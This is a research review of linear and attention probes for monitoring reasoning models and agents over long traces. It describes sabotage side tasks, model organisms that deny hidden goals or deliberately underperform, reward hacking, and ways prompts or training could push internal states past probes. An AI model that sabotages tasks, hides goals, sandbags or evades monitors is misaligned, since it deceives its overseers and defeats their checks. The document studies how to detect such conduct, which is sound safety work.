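In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a maths problem correctly. Qwen3-8B attempted 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems with its reasoning mode on. David read its last-layer activations at ten points between the 4th and the 512th reasoning token and fitted a new probe at each point. After four tokens, too few for the model to have worked anything out, the AUROC was already 0.84. It stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens and then declined.

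David attributes the decline to survivorship, not to the probe getting worse over longer traces. Easy problems finish early and drop out of the sample, leaving mostly hard ones. The sample shrinks from 1,500 partial traces at four tokens to 566 at 512 tokens.

The effect can be large. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so 73% of its correct answers but only 18% of its wrong ones came from easy problems. A classifier using only the easy or hard label would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.77, but would do no better than chance once only hard problems remained. At four tokens, David's probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so if every easy trace dropped out, its overall AUROC would fall from 0.84 to about 0.72 without any change in the activations.

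Within each difficulty group, the probes' AUROC rose at first, reaching 0.84 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones by 32 tokens, and accuracy stayed nearly constant as traces went on. One result fits the survivorship explanation less well. If longer traces were harder to classify, the early AUROC should have been lower when David kept only those traces, but it was still above 0.84.

The late figures are also noisy. The test set was a fifth of 566 traces, or about 113, and most had wrong answers, so an AUROC near 0.75 could easily be off by 0.1. David stopped generation at 512 tokens, so some of the longest traces may count as wrong only because they were cut off. Each length had its own probe, so the study can't show whether a probe fitted on short traces would work on long ones. It does show that a decline in probe performance with trace length means little unless the same traces are used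 at every length.

### A drop on traces over 16,000 tokens

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether probes transfer from shorter traces to longer ones. Their probes use the activation at one token to predict which tenth of the trace the token falls in, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers trained the probes on maths traces of up to 16,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the results for probes on a middle layer.

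| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Accuracy, longer traces | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 57% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% | 24% |

The losses are large for two of the three models. On long traces, the DeepScaleR probe was off by 2.95 tenths on average, worse than the average error of 2.5 from always guessing a tenth near the middle.

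But progress is a poor label for this purpose, because it depends on the trace's final length. Token 8,000 is 80% of the way through a 10,000-token trace but only 40% of the way through a 20,000-token one. If a probe could read the token count perfectly and had learned that traces usually run to 10,000 tokens, then on a 20,000-token trace it would predict the final tenth from the halfway point onwards and be right about the tenth only 15% of the time. That is close to the DeepScaleR result, and it could happen even if the activations stayed just as readable.

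Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also caution that their probes may partly track token position and expected length. They trained models to write progress estimates into their own reasoning, and those estimates generally got worse on longer traces too. This suggests that progress is harder to predict on long traces, whatever the method. The probes do get worse on longer traces, but that is weak evidence about a probe whose label doesn't change with length, such as one for cyberattack requests.

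### Predicting a harmful answer

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) is the closest of these studies to misconduct monitoring. Its probes predict whether a reasoning model will refuse or comply with a harmful request. Chan and colleagues used open models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on maths and science problems. They cut each trace after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and had an automatic judge label the answer safe or unsafe. The probe read the last layer's activations at the sentence's final token.

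They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall, for the safe answers. For one 7-billion-parameter model with 500-token traces, the probe scored between 69 and 74 on three sets of harmful requests. GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning text, scored between 51 and 55. Human annotators also did worse than the probe in a smaller comparison. The reasoning text can mislead a reader. In one trace, the model states that the task is illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gives the instructions anyway.

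The probe's lead was less clear when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On two models that DeepSeek distilled from its larger reasoning model, the best text classifier beat the probe, slightly on one (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly on the other (61.1 against 54.2).

As traces got longer, the probe's F1 stayed around 70 while the fine-tuned text classifiers declined slightly. This is decent evidence that a safety probe needn't get worse as a model reasons for longer, but the longest reasoning budget was 8,000 tokens, and none of these models had been trained to make its reasoning look innocent.

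Chan and colleagues also tested transfer between trace lengths, but from complete traces to partial ones. Probes trained on complete traces worked on partial ones, and did better than probes trained specifically to predict ahead. F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The starting score of 50 suggests that much of the signal comes from the request itself. A monitor for long inference would have to transfer the other way, from early states in a trace to states much later than any in its training set.

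### Answers that settle before the trace ends

A probe can sometimes predict a model's final answer early because the model has already settled on it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that predict the final multiple-choice answers of models including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the best attention probes predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. On easy questions, they could often predict it almost from the first token, well before another language model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started with low accuracy and improved along with the text.

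Linear probes that read one token at a time never exceeded 31.85% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. Another kind of probe succeeded almost completely on the same task, so a researcher who tried only linear probes might have concluded that a reasoning model's states are unreadable.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues located the point in a reasoning trace where the answer settles. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability of its answer. The probability usually jumped at a single sentence. In traces from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The answer settled between 43% and 68% of the way through that model's traces, depending on the task, and between 13% and 23% of the way through those from Google's Gemma 4.

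The text after that point had little influence on the answer. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers corrupted 20% of the numbers before that point, and in 95% when they corrupted 20% of the numbers after it. Much of the later text still reads like deliberation, with expressions of doubt and repeated checks of the result.

Scalena and colleagues then trained attention probes on one set of maths problems to recognise three stages: no answer yet, a provisional answer, and the final answer. On harder maths, logic puzzles and science questions, the probes promptly detected the point where the model settled on its answer in 69% to 99% of traces and missed it altogether in at most 2%. The highest miss rate was 25%, for the Gemma probe on the familiar maths problems. On one unseen task, the probe for another model fired too early in 21% of traces.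 The researchers didn't test agents or long tasks, and gpt-oss-20b's traces on the training problems were only about 300 to 700 tokens long.

The two studies disagree about what determines when a model settles on an answer. Goodfire emphasises the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues emphasise the model family. They may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

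Token position doesn't reliably indicate what a model is doing. At token 5,000, the model may still be searching for an approach in one trace and checking an answer for the fourth time in another. If a probe's errors increase late in a trace, the model may have moved from working to checking, and the late activations could be quite ordinary for the model. A probe trained only on text from the working stage would then need examples of checking.

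### What the activations add to the text

A probe can reach a high AUROC inside a trace without finding anything a reader would miss. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a correctness probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks. On hard maths problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, while the text classifier reached 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. The probe's advantage was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had decided in advance would count as meaningful.

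David's margin over a text-free baseline was much larger, more than 0.21 even at the 8th token. But that baseline used only trace length and the model's uncertainty about its next token, and a richer one might have made the margin much smaller.

Subhnil and colleagues also asked what kinds of failure the probe catches. They resumed each wrong trace several times from each of many points and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. In some traces, the model could not solve the problem even from the start. In others, it could have recovered at every point they checked. In a third group, it could have recovered until a particular step, after which it almost never did.

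With a cutoff at 50% predicted correctness, the probe for the larger model missed 81% of the traces with such a fatal step and 47% of those that stayed recoverable. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The AUROC for separating the groups was 0.76 with the first probe's scores and 0.40 with the second's. So the first probe's higher miss rate on fatal traces came largely from how the researchers trained it, and they could change that rate without changing the model's states.

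Finding the fatal step was harder. Its median position was 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so the simplest rule is to pick a fixed fraction of the trace's length. Probes trained to find the step in the smaller model's traces didn't beat this rule in any of ten runs, though an average of five probes did under one of two training settings. The labels are rough because each rests on 4 to 16 continuations. Also, for about half the traces, the activation stored for the last step came from an earlier one. Even so, a monitor meant to locate where a long trace goes wrong should have to beat a rule that uses only the trace's length.

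Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks meant to be hard for a monitor that reads only the reasoning. They tested probes and GPT-5.2 on data like the training examples and on data about different subjects. Their main score multiplies the share of positive cases a method catches by the share of negative cases it clears. Guessing scores 0.25, and a method that gives every case the same verdict scores zero. The table shows results on new kinds of data. Where an arrow appears, the earlier score comes first.

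| What the method must predict | Probes | GPT-5.2 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | AUROC above 0.90 for every probe | Worse than chance |
| Whether Gemma, told it may delete itself, will do so next turn | Linear probes clearly ahead, though AUROC is similar | Moderately above chance |
| Whether the reasoning will raise or lower the model's stated confidence | Near zero | Near chance |
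| Whether the model agreed only because the user stated a view | 0.81 → about chance (linear) | 0.83 → about chance |
| Whether the model relied on a hint from a "Stanford professor" | 0.60 → 0.67 (attention) | 0.77 → 0.46 |
| Whether the answer is one the model seldom gives | Barely above chance | Barely above chance |
| Whether the trace is unusually long for that question | Attention probe about level with GPT-5.2 | Better than most probes |
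| How undecided the model is partway through (share of variance explained) | 0.42 → −0.88 (attention) | 0.25 → −1.64 |
| Which sentences to keep when shortening a trace | Not tested | No method did well |

Several of these collapses are at least partly due to badly placed thresholds. On the confidence task, the attention probe scored near zero although its AUROC was 0.6, so it had some signal but the wrong threshold. On the task about agreeing with the user, AUROC also fell much less than the main score. The negative values in the eighth row mean the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, and the researchers suspect that the methods detected real uncertainty but put it on the wrong scale. An operator could fix such failures with a modest number of labelled cases from the new setting.

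The new data differed in subject, for example sarcasm instead of moral dilemmas, and several of the test sets controlled for length. In the test of whether the model was about to stop, Ivanova and colleagues balanced positive and negative cases within each 500-token range, because traces near their end tend to be long and a probe could otherwise score well by detecting length. Probes that read reasoning can therefore fail badly on a new subject even when length is controlled for. But the test sets were small, with 58 cases for the first task and 100 for the second, and every task used a single model.

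### Rounding errors that change the text

Long generation also makes a probe's output depend on incidental details of how the hardware does arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change with how many requests a server processes at once, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt can produce slightly different activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes that detect spam or classify the sentiment of film reviews, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

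Only 0.076% of verdicts differed between two runs at the end of the prompt, but 2.76% differed by the 20th generated token. About 96% of those differences came from the roughly one-fifth of cases in which the two runs had written different text. In these cases, 12.9% of verdicts differed, compared with 0.15% where the text matched. Two runs can produce different text because a tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, which then affects the tokens that follow.

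The noise thus had little effect on the probes but often changed the generated text. With a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size made runs produce different tokens in 25% of cases by the 20th token. Over a 10,000-token trace in that format, nearly every pair of runs would presumably diverge, and they might also reach different conclusions. With a 32-bit format, none of the 201,960 probe verdicts changed. The verdict changes in the 16-bit format had no overall direction and moved AUROC by at most 0.05 percentage points. They would add no systematic error to a monitor, but a team that reran a suspicious trace to check an alarm could find that the alarm did not recur.

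Accuracy in Khatri's data also fell in a way that survivorship can't explain. On the cases where both runs wrote the same text throughout, it dropped from 94.6% at the end of the prompt to 87.7% at the 20th token. The cases were the same at each position, and each position had its own probe. The later activations probably carry less information about whether the original message was spam or the review was positive, because the model is now writing something else. The drop occurred within 20 tokens, so accuracy can fall without long inference or an unusual state. This is a good reason to score every token, or the end of the prompt, instead of only the latest token.

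### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models don't write out their intermediate reasoning. They feed the final vector from one position back in as the next input, so there is no reasoning text to monitor and probes become much more important.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to reason about social dilemmas in six such vectors. One trigger in the prompt "armed" the model, making it reason towards immoral conduct while still giving a moral answer. When the prompt also contained a second trigger, the model gave the immoral answer 87.6% of the time. Ramjee trained probes on pairs where the answers differed, then tested them on pairs where the answers were equally moral but only one model state was armed.

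The probe on the first vector detected the armed state with 89.4% accuracy, but the probe on the sixth reached only 58.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every case had exactly six vectors, so the drop was not caused by some cases ending earlier than others. On pairs like those in training, accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 88.7%.

Ramjee attributes the probe's failure to the armed model's later vectors converging on those of the harmless one, because both are about to give the same answer. If so, the model's state became *more* ordinary, and a monitor that flags activations far from its training data would have missed this failure too. Taking the highest score over all six vectors would probably work better than reading only the last. The model was tiny and its flaw was planted, so the result is only weak evidence about larger systems.

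Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that vector reasoning can be fairly legible. They translated the vectors of two small models into their nearest vocabulary tokens and recovered the expected steps for 65% to 93% of correctly solved arithmetic problems. On two logic tasks, the models almost always gave the same answers without vector reasoning. Neither result involves a trained probe, and both provide little evidence about vector reasoning that runs for thousands of steps.

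### An experiment that could separate the causes

No published study appears to have measured both how far activations are from a probe's training data and how often the probe errs along the same long traces, but two come close. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) measures drift in activations using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one cloud of points would have to move to become another. Drift grew as traces went on, and among traces at a similar position, a larger distance was weakly but consistently associated with lower accuracy of the model, rather than of a probe. Subhnil and colleagues measured how far each step's activation lay from those in correct traces of the same problem. This distance was no better than chance at identifying the fatal step, with an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer they tested, though they used only 76 traces.

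A direct test, with labels that are correct by construction, seems feasible with existing open models. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* is a useful precedent because it compares the same problem with and without an injected error, so the two versions are equally hard. For misconduct, each prompt could contain the sentence "give a subtly wrong answer if the problem number is even", with an odd problem number in one version and an even one in the other. Both versions would contain the same instruction, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting its wording. Researchers would keep only the traces in which the model did what its version called for.

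The next step is to vary length without varying difficulty. Ivanova and colleagues sampled 200 traces per question and found one that took 685 words and another that took 2,903 to reach the same answer. Comparing short and long traces from the same problem would remove the main source of survivorship bias. Length could still correlate with confusion, since a model that makes a mistake needs extra time to fix it. The experimenter could address this by picking traces at random and blocking the model's first few attempts to stop, which would lengthen those traces for a reason unrelated to the problem.

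The researchers would train the probe only on short traces and keep its threshold fixed. They would apply it to the same number of ten-token windows from every trace, so that differences in aggregation couldn't affect the result. They would also save each text and run it back through the model with the same numerical setting each time, so that rounding couldn't change the words between measurements.

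For each window, they would compute the Mahalanobis distance from the probe's training activations, using only the directions in which those activations vary appreciably. They should leave out the component along the probe's weight vector w, because otherwise an unusually high or low score would by itself produce a large distance. Errors would then seem to go with distance even if nothing else about the state was unusual. Fresh short traces would show how much distance is normal.

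The analysis could then be a logistic regression:

log-odds of a probe error = a + b·distance + c·log(position) + controls,

with a separate constant a for each problem. The controls would include whether the model's answer was wrong and whether it had already settled, which the cut-and-answer method of Scalena and colleagues can establish. If unusual states cause the errors, b should be clearly positive and c close to zero. If b is close to zero and c is positive, length does its damage some other way.

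The overall error rate isn't enough to settle this, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of the windows in short traces and 60% of those in long traces are far from the training data. The table gives the probe's error rates in two hypothetical cases.

| Windows | Unusual states to blame: short traces | Unusual states to blame: long traces | Something else to blame: short traces | Something else to blame: long traces |
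|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | 4% | 4% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Far from the training data | 20% | 20% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| All | 5.6% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 13.6% |

A study that reported only the bottom row would show the same increase in both scenarios. Most existing evidence on length comes from studies of this kind.

The experiment would need more data than several of these studies had: about 435 independent traces in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in errors from 5% to 10%. The researchers should also count missed sabotage and false alarms separately. Computing AUROC for near and far windows would help them tell whether errors in the far windows come from a threshold failure or a ranking failure, which would be much harder to fix.

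Even a clearly positive b would leave some doubt about cause, because something else about a trace could make both its activations unusual and its sabotage hard to detect. One check is to keep the last few sentences of a long trace, delete most of the earlier text, and run the probe again on those same sentences. If the distance shrinks and the errors disappear, the accumulated context was responsible. Some agents discard their earlier reasoning as they work, so this deletion already happens in ordinary use.

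## Tests on agents working through long tasks

At each step of a task, an agent reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, so by the end of a long task its context may hold dozens of tool outputs as well as its own reasoning. In the largest test of probes on such tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI trained probes on the 163,016 transcripts of their FIBS dataset, which are mostly artificial conversations. They then applied the probes unchanged to agents with secret instructions to sabotage a task.

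### A question after every action

The probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes are false, not an intention to deceive. This avoids some of the labelling problems that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised, but such a probe could miss an agent that misleads people using only true statements. Half the training examples are honest. In nearly all the others, the model contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the same transcript, such as a tool's output. These examples can be labelled without knowing anything about the particular model, which made it possible to build such a large dataset.

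About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. These transcripts include all four combinations of honest and deceptive answers and replies, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the original answer was wrong. Another 18% come from groups of transcripts in which models lied in games, under pressure or in disreputable personas. The remaining 6% include false reports of what a tool returned and some extremely long transcripts.

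An agent's step may contain only a tool call, with no statement for the probe to judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore add a question after every tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" If the agent has gone off task, "No." is a lie. The researchers fill in the agent's answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and use the difference between the probe's two scores.

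Taking the difference between two answers gives some protection against unusual internal states. As with the margin score that Lampinen and colleagues used, drift that affects both answers equally cancels out and can't cause a threshold failure, but drift that affects them differently still can.

They compared four probes, all of which read six layers spread over the middle and later parts of the model:

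- The linear ensemble averages six linear probes, one per layer, at the last token.
- The MLP ensemble does the same with six small neural networks.
- The covariance probe reads every token of the added question and answer. It uses the average activation and also how different components of the activation vary together from token to token.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across the same tokens and across layers. It has about 7 million parameters for most of the models, compared with tens of thousands or fewer for the linear ensemble.

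The two ensembles lose part of the protection that the difference provides, because they convert scores to probabilities before subtracting. Scores of 1 and −1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, a difference of 0.46. Raising both scores by 4 pushes both probabilities close to 1 and shrinks the difference to 0.04. The axial probe limits its output to between −10 and 10, so an activation far from the training data can't produce an arbitrarily extreme score but can still produce a confidently wrong one.

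### Sabotage in two test environments

In SHADE-Arena, an agent has an ordinary task, such as paying back a user's friends, and a secret side task, such as sending money to someone else. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 of the 26 scenarios and left out mostly those whose individual steps are hard to label. Nine open models attempted each scenario 25 times with the side task and 25 times without it. BashArena has longer system-administration tasks, with side tasks that compromise a computer's security. Only the largest model of each family attempted these: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

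Claude Haiku 5.5 judged whether each step, taken by itself, served the side task. The first step that did and every later step in that run count as positive. Earlier steps and all steps in honest runs count as negative.

The text monitors read the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, but not its reasoning or its secret instructions. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap is much wider at a strict threshold. The table gives each detector's recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the same BashArena steps.

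| Agent | AUROC, Haiku 5.5 | AUROC, covariance probe | Recall, Haiku 5.5 | Recall, agent's model as monitor | Recall, covariance probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 0% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

Some of the text monitors' disadvantage comes from their scoring scale, which runs from 0 to 100. Nemotron-3 Ultra gave the maximum score to 1.03% of the harmless steps, so even the highest threshold would have exceeded the 1% limit on false alarms, and it flagged nothing. Refusals also distorted the comparison. On Qwen's SHADE-Arena runs, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess about half of the sabotage steps and 5% of the harmless ones, and the researchers counted each refusal as maximum suspicion. A strong text monitor that answered every request might do considerably better.

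The probes' lead on SHADE-Arena was less consistent. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the best probe caught 64.5% of the sabotage steps and GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1%. No probe design was best for every agent. The covariance probe caught 73.0% of Qwen's sabotage steps but only 29.1% of Nemotron-3 Ultra's. The linear ensemble did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra, catching 45.6%. An operator would have to choose a design before seeing such results.

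Increasing the training data from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC for all 12 combinations of probe and large model, and the gain was clear in 9 of them. Most gains were 0.01 or less, but the MLP ensemble gained 0.175 on Kimi K3. Increasing variety had less effect. Drawing 39,000 transcripts from 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This may be because 19 of the families were all made by adding a question to an existing dataset, so doubling the number of families doesn't add much variety.

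FAR.AI has since published *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several domains. *SynthDeception* tests how well probes trained on these scenarios detect deception and sabotage, and how the FIBS probes perform on the same scenarios as models get larger. Training on agent scenarios is a sensible next step because most FIBS transcripts are not much like those of an agent at work.

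### What the model has in context when the probe reads it

Most of the main results don't test the probes on long reasoning traces, which should be unfamiliar to them because only 5.5% of the training transcripts contain reasoning. A Qwen3.5 or Nemotron-3 agent can see its reasoning from earlier steps while it works. But when the researchers add their question, the chat template (the rules that format a conversation for the model) removes that reasoning, including the reasoning for the step under review. The model then processes the shortened transcript, and the prefilled answer has an empty reasoning section.

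For these models, the probe therefore reads activations from the same model processing its visible actions again, not the activations that occurred while the agent was planning its sabotage. This may well be a good way to build a monitor, because it makes the input more like the training data, although it requires extra processing. But results obtained this way are only weak evidence that probes stay reliable in the states that long reasoning produces.

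Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the Nemotron-3 models on the same steps with the reasoning kept or removed. Keeping it lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on Nano, the smallest model, leaving the four probes between 0.47 and 0.60. AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.08 on the middle-sized model and changed by less than 0.02 on the largest.

This comparison is one of the cleanest available because the action and its label stay the same and the probes read only the added question and answer. Neither survivorship nor dilution over a longer text can therefore explain the drop. The extra reasoning in the context must have changed the activations in a way that worsened the probes' performance. It is unclear whether the length or the content of the reasoning caused this, or whether the resulting activations were far from the training data. The probes on Nano were also weak to begin with.

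Another test used hints to push models into multiple-choice answers they didn't give without the hint. Keeping the reasoning raised AUROC on all three Nemotron-3 models and on Kimi K3. But the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98–100% of the deceptive cases and only 60–74% of the honest ones, so the probes may have been detecting those mentions.

Kimi K3 provides the best evidence that probes can work on long reasoning. Its template keeps all earlier reasoning, and the researchers ran it at its highest reasoning setting. The covariance and axial probes still reached an AUROC of 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.89 for the linear ensemble. Larger probes had no advantage on Nemotron-3 with the reasoning kept, so the Kimi K3 result does not establish that they handle reasoning better in general.

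The agent's secret instructions also remain in the context, and this gives the probe information that the text monitors lack. A probe that detected only those instructions would score every step of a sabotage run above every step of an honest one. In Qwen's SHADE-Arena runs, 11,021 of the negative steps come from honest runs and 5,875 from sabotage runs before the sabotage begins. With ties counting as half, the AUROC of such a probe would be

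(11,021 + ½ × 5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 0.83.

A probe that responds to the secret instructions would do better still if its scores also rose with the step number, because every positive step in a sabotage run comes after every negative one. The instructions alone can't explain the covariance probe's 73% recall, since a probe that scored all steps of sabotage runs equally couldn't catch any sabotage without also flagging the 5,875 earlier steps. A useful control would be a classifier given only the step number and whether the run has secret instructions. A probe that relies on those instructions might miss an agent that misbehaves without being told to, because they wouldn't be in its context.

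A probe can do well on agent transcripts without reading the agent's activations. *AgentDecept* replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, although GLM's activations can't contain anything about Gemini's internal state beyond what the transcript reveals. It caught 56.8% of the positive runs at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that allowed them on 1%. A high AUROC on agent runs may therefore reflect only information that is already in the text.

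### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled out that explanation in a separate test, where the text is the same and only the model differs. They used eight model organisms built from Qwen3.6-27B, seven from Cooney and colleagues, each of which has a hidden goal and denies it. Whether the same denial is a lie depends on whether the organism giving it has that goal, so a text monitor can't tell lies from honest denials without knowing how each model was trained.

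The new organism steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider. The probe separated this organism's denials of the goal from another organism's honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest answers. The researchers had removed the reasoning, so the signal must have come from how training changed the model's weights.

The new organism pursues its goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For users on the free tier it behaves normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. These denials are arguably true in that setting, so the probe seems to have detected what the model was disposed to do in the current context. This is useful for monitoring, but it means a probe may miss a harmful persona that isn't active.

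The other organisms' lies were harder to detect. Across all eight organisms, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, and at a 2% false-positive rate it caught between 5% and 94% of the lies, with a median of 40%. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median recall of 39%. The researchers asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes".

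The AUROC was lowest, at 0.63, for the organism that underperforms on maths questions. When the researchers put an example of its deliberately poor work earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93, and it rose for the other seven organisms too. Context can therefore make a hidden goal easier to detect, so a probe might work better in a long run where the agent has already acted on its goal.

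These results weaken the case that probes can't detect trained lies, which rested partly on the sharp drop that Cooney and colleagues found. On the seven shared organisms, the axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different questions and different honest answers, and the axial probe's inputs also included the organisms' reasoning, which states the hidden goal. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same FIBS data had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 across layers, so the larger probe design accounts for somewhere between half and all of the improvement.

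These probes were also trained on each organism's own activations, so a developer might have to retrain the probe whenever the model's weights changed to get similar performance. The test includes only lies that the organism's reasoning reveals, even though the probe doesn't need that reasoning as input. It also uses short conversations. Putting the same denial at the end of a 50-step run would show whether the signal lasts through a long task.

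### False alarms over long runs

Qwen3.5-397B averaged 31 steps per run on SHADE-Arena and 67 on BashArena, where Nemotron-3 Ultra averaged 95. On these longer runs, asking whether the agent did anything the user had not requested produced too many false positives, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a more specific question instead: "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" This change raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for Qwen and Nemotron-3 Ultra, and by up to 0.12 for Kimi K3.

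An ambiguous question, rather than length itself, may explain the false positives. In 610 of the 628 BashArena tasks, the agent has to use a database that it can reach only after changing the firewall settings. An honest agent that changes them has arguably done something the user didn't ask for, and a longer run gives it more occasions to do so. If the probe responds to these changes, the model isn't necessarily in an unfamiliar state. The specific question removes the ambiguity, but an operator can ask it only after guessing what form the misconduct will take.

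The published results pool all the steps in each environment, so they don't show whether errors become more common later in a run. On Kimi K3, the covariance probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, where runs averaged 24 steps, and 0.99 on BashArena, where they averaged 39. AUROC was therefore no lower in the environment with longer runs, but this comparison is rough because the tasks and the questions also differ.

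The researchers discarded runs that overflowed the model's context window. This removed very few runs by the large models, but Qwen3.5-397B overflowed on every attempt at one BashArena task. In two of those attempts, it overflowed during a single response of more than 230,000 tokens. A model partway through such a response may well be in an unusual internal state, but no probe scored these responses.

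For the agent tests, the researchers set each threshold using harmless steps from the same test, so the results don't show whether a threshold set on other data would work. The recall figures also assume that the operator already has thousands of harmless steps from the same kind of task. In shorter tests, the researchers reused a threshold they had set on FIBS for a 5% false-positive rate. On politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China sometimes give false answers, the axial probe caught 86–100% of the clearest falsehoods from Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more and flagged at most 4% of the truthful answers. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it flagged most of the truthful answers. Thresholds can therefore transfer to new short conversations, at least for larger models, but whether they transfer to long runs is unknown.

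Qwen's honest BashArena runs averaged 78 steps. By Gao's calculation, which treats each check as independent, a 1% false-positive rate per step would flag about 54% of runs that long. The true share is lower if false alarms come in bursts. Long runs also give the monitor more chances to catch real sabotage, which lasted an average of 38 steps in Qwen's BashArena runs. Operators would find results for whole runs more useful than results for individual steps.

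Label errors could account for some of the apparent false alarms. When the judge was also given the agent's reasoning, its labels for SHADE-Arena steps differed from the original labels in an estimated 2.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% when it repeated the original labeling task. That difference rate is large enough to matter when the false-positive limit is 1%. If the judge marks the start of sabotage several steps late, a probe that flags it on time is counted as wrong for those steps. Steps in honest runs always count as harmless, so this problem affects only the sabotage runs.

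### Probes for reward hacking

The sabotaging agents were following instructions, but models also misbehave in agent tasks without being told to. A common form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what the developer intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, reports it in 50–96% of runs with three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. The paper's definition is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

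Goodfire researchers identified an internal signal of reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. They report that their probes generalise well beyond the training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read the reasoning trace. This is encouraging for long tasks because the signal came from simple examples and the agents had no secret instructions for a probe to detect. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

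If 96% of runs contain reward hacking, even a monitor that flagged runs at random would be right 96% of the time and would catch some cases that a text monitor missed. Comparing what two monitors catch is therefore meaningful only if they have the same false-positive rate. That rate is hard to measure on such a benchmark because a thousand runs would include only about 40 harmless ones, fewer than the 59 needed, by Gao's calculation, to confirm that the rate is below even 5%.

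## What happens when prompts or training push against the probe

In most tests so far, nobody was trying to lower the probe's score, as somebody might in deployment. A user can write an adversarial prompt, and a developer can reward innocent-looking reasoning during training or let the probe's score affect the reward. Each of these can create internal states that are missing from the probe's training data, even in short texts.

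### Where the pressure comes from

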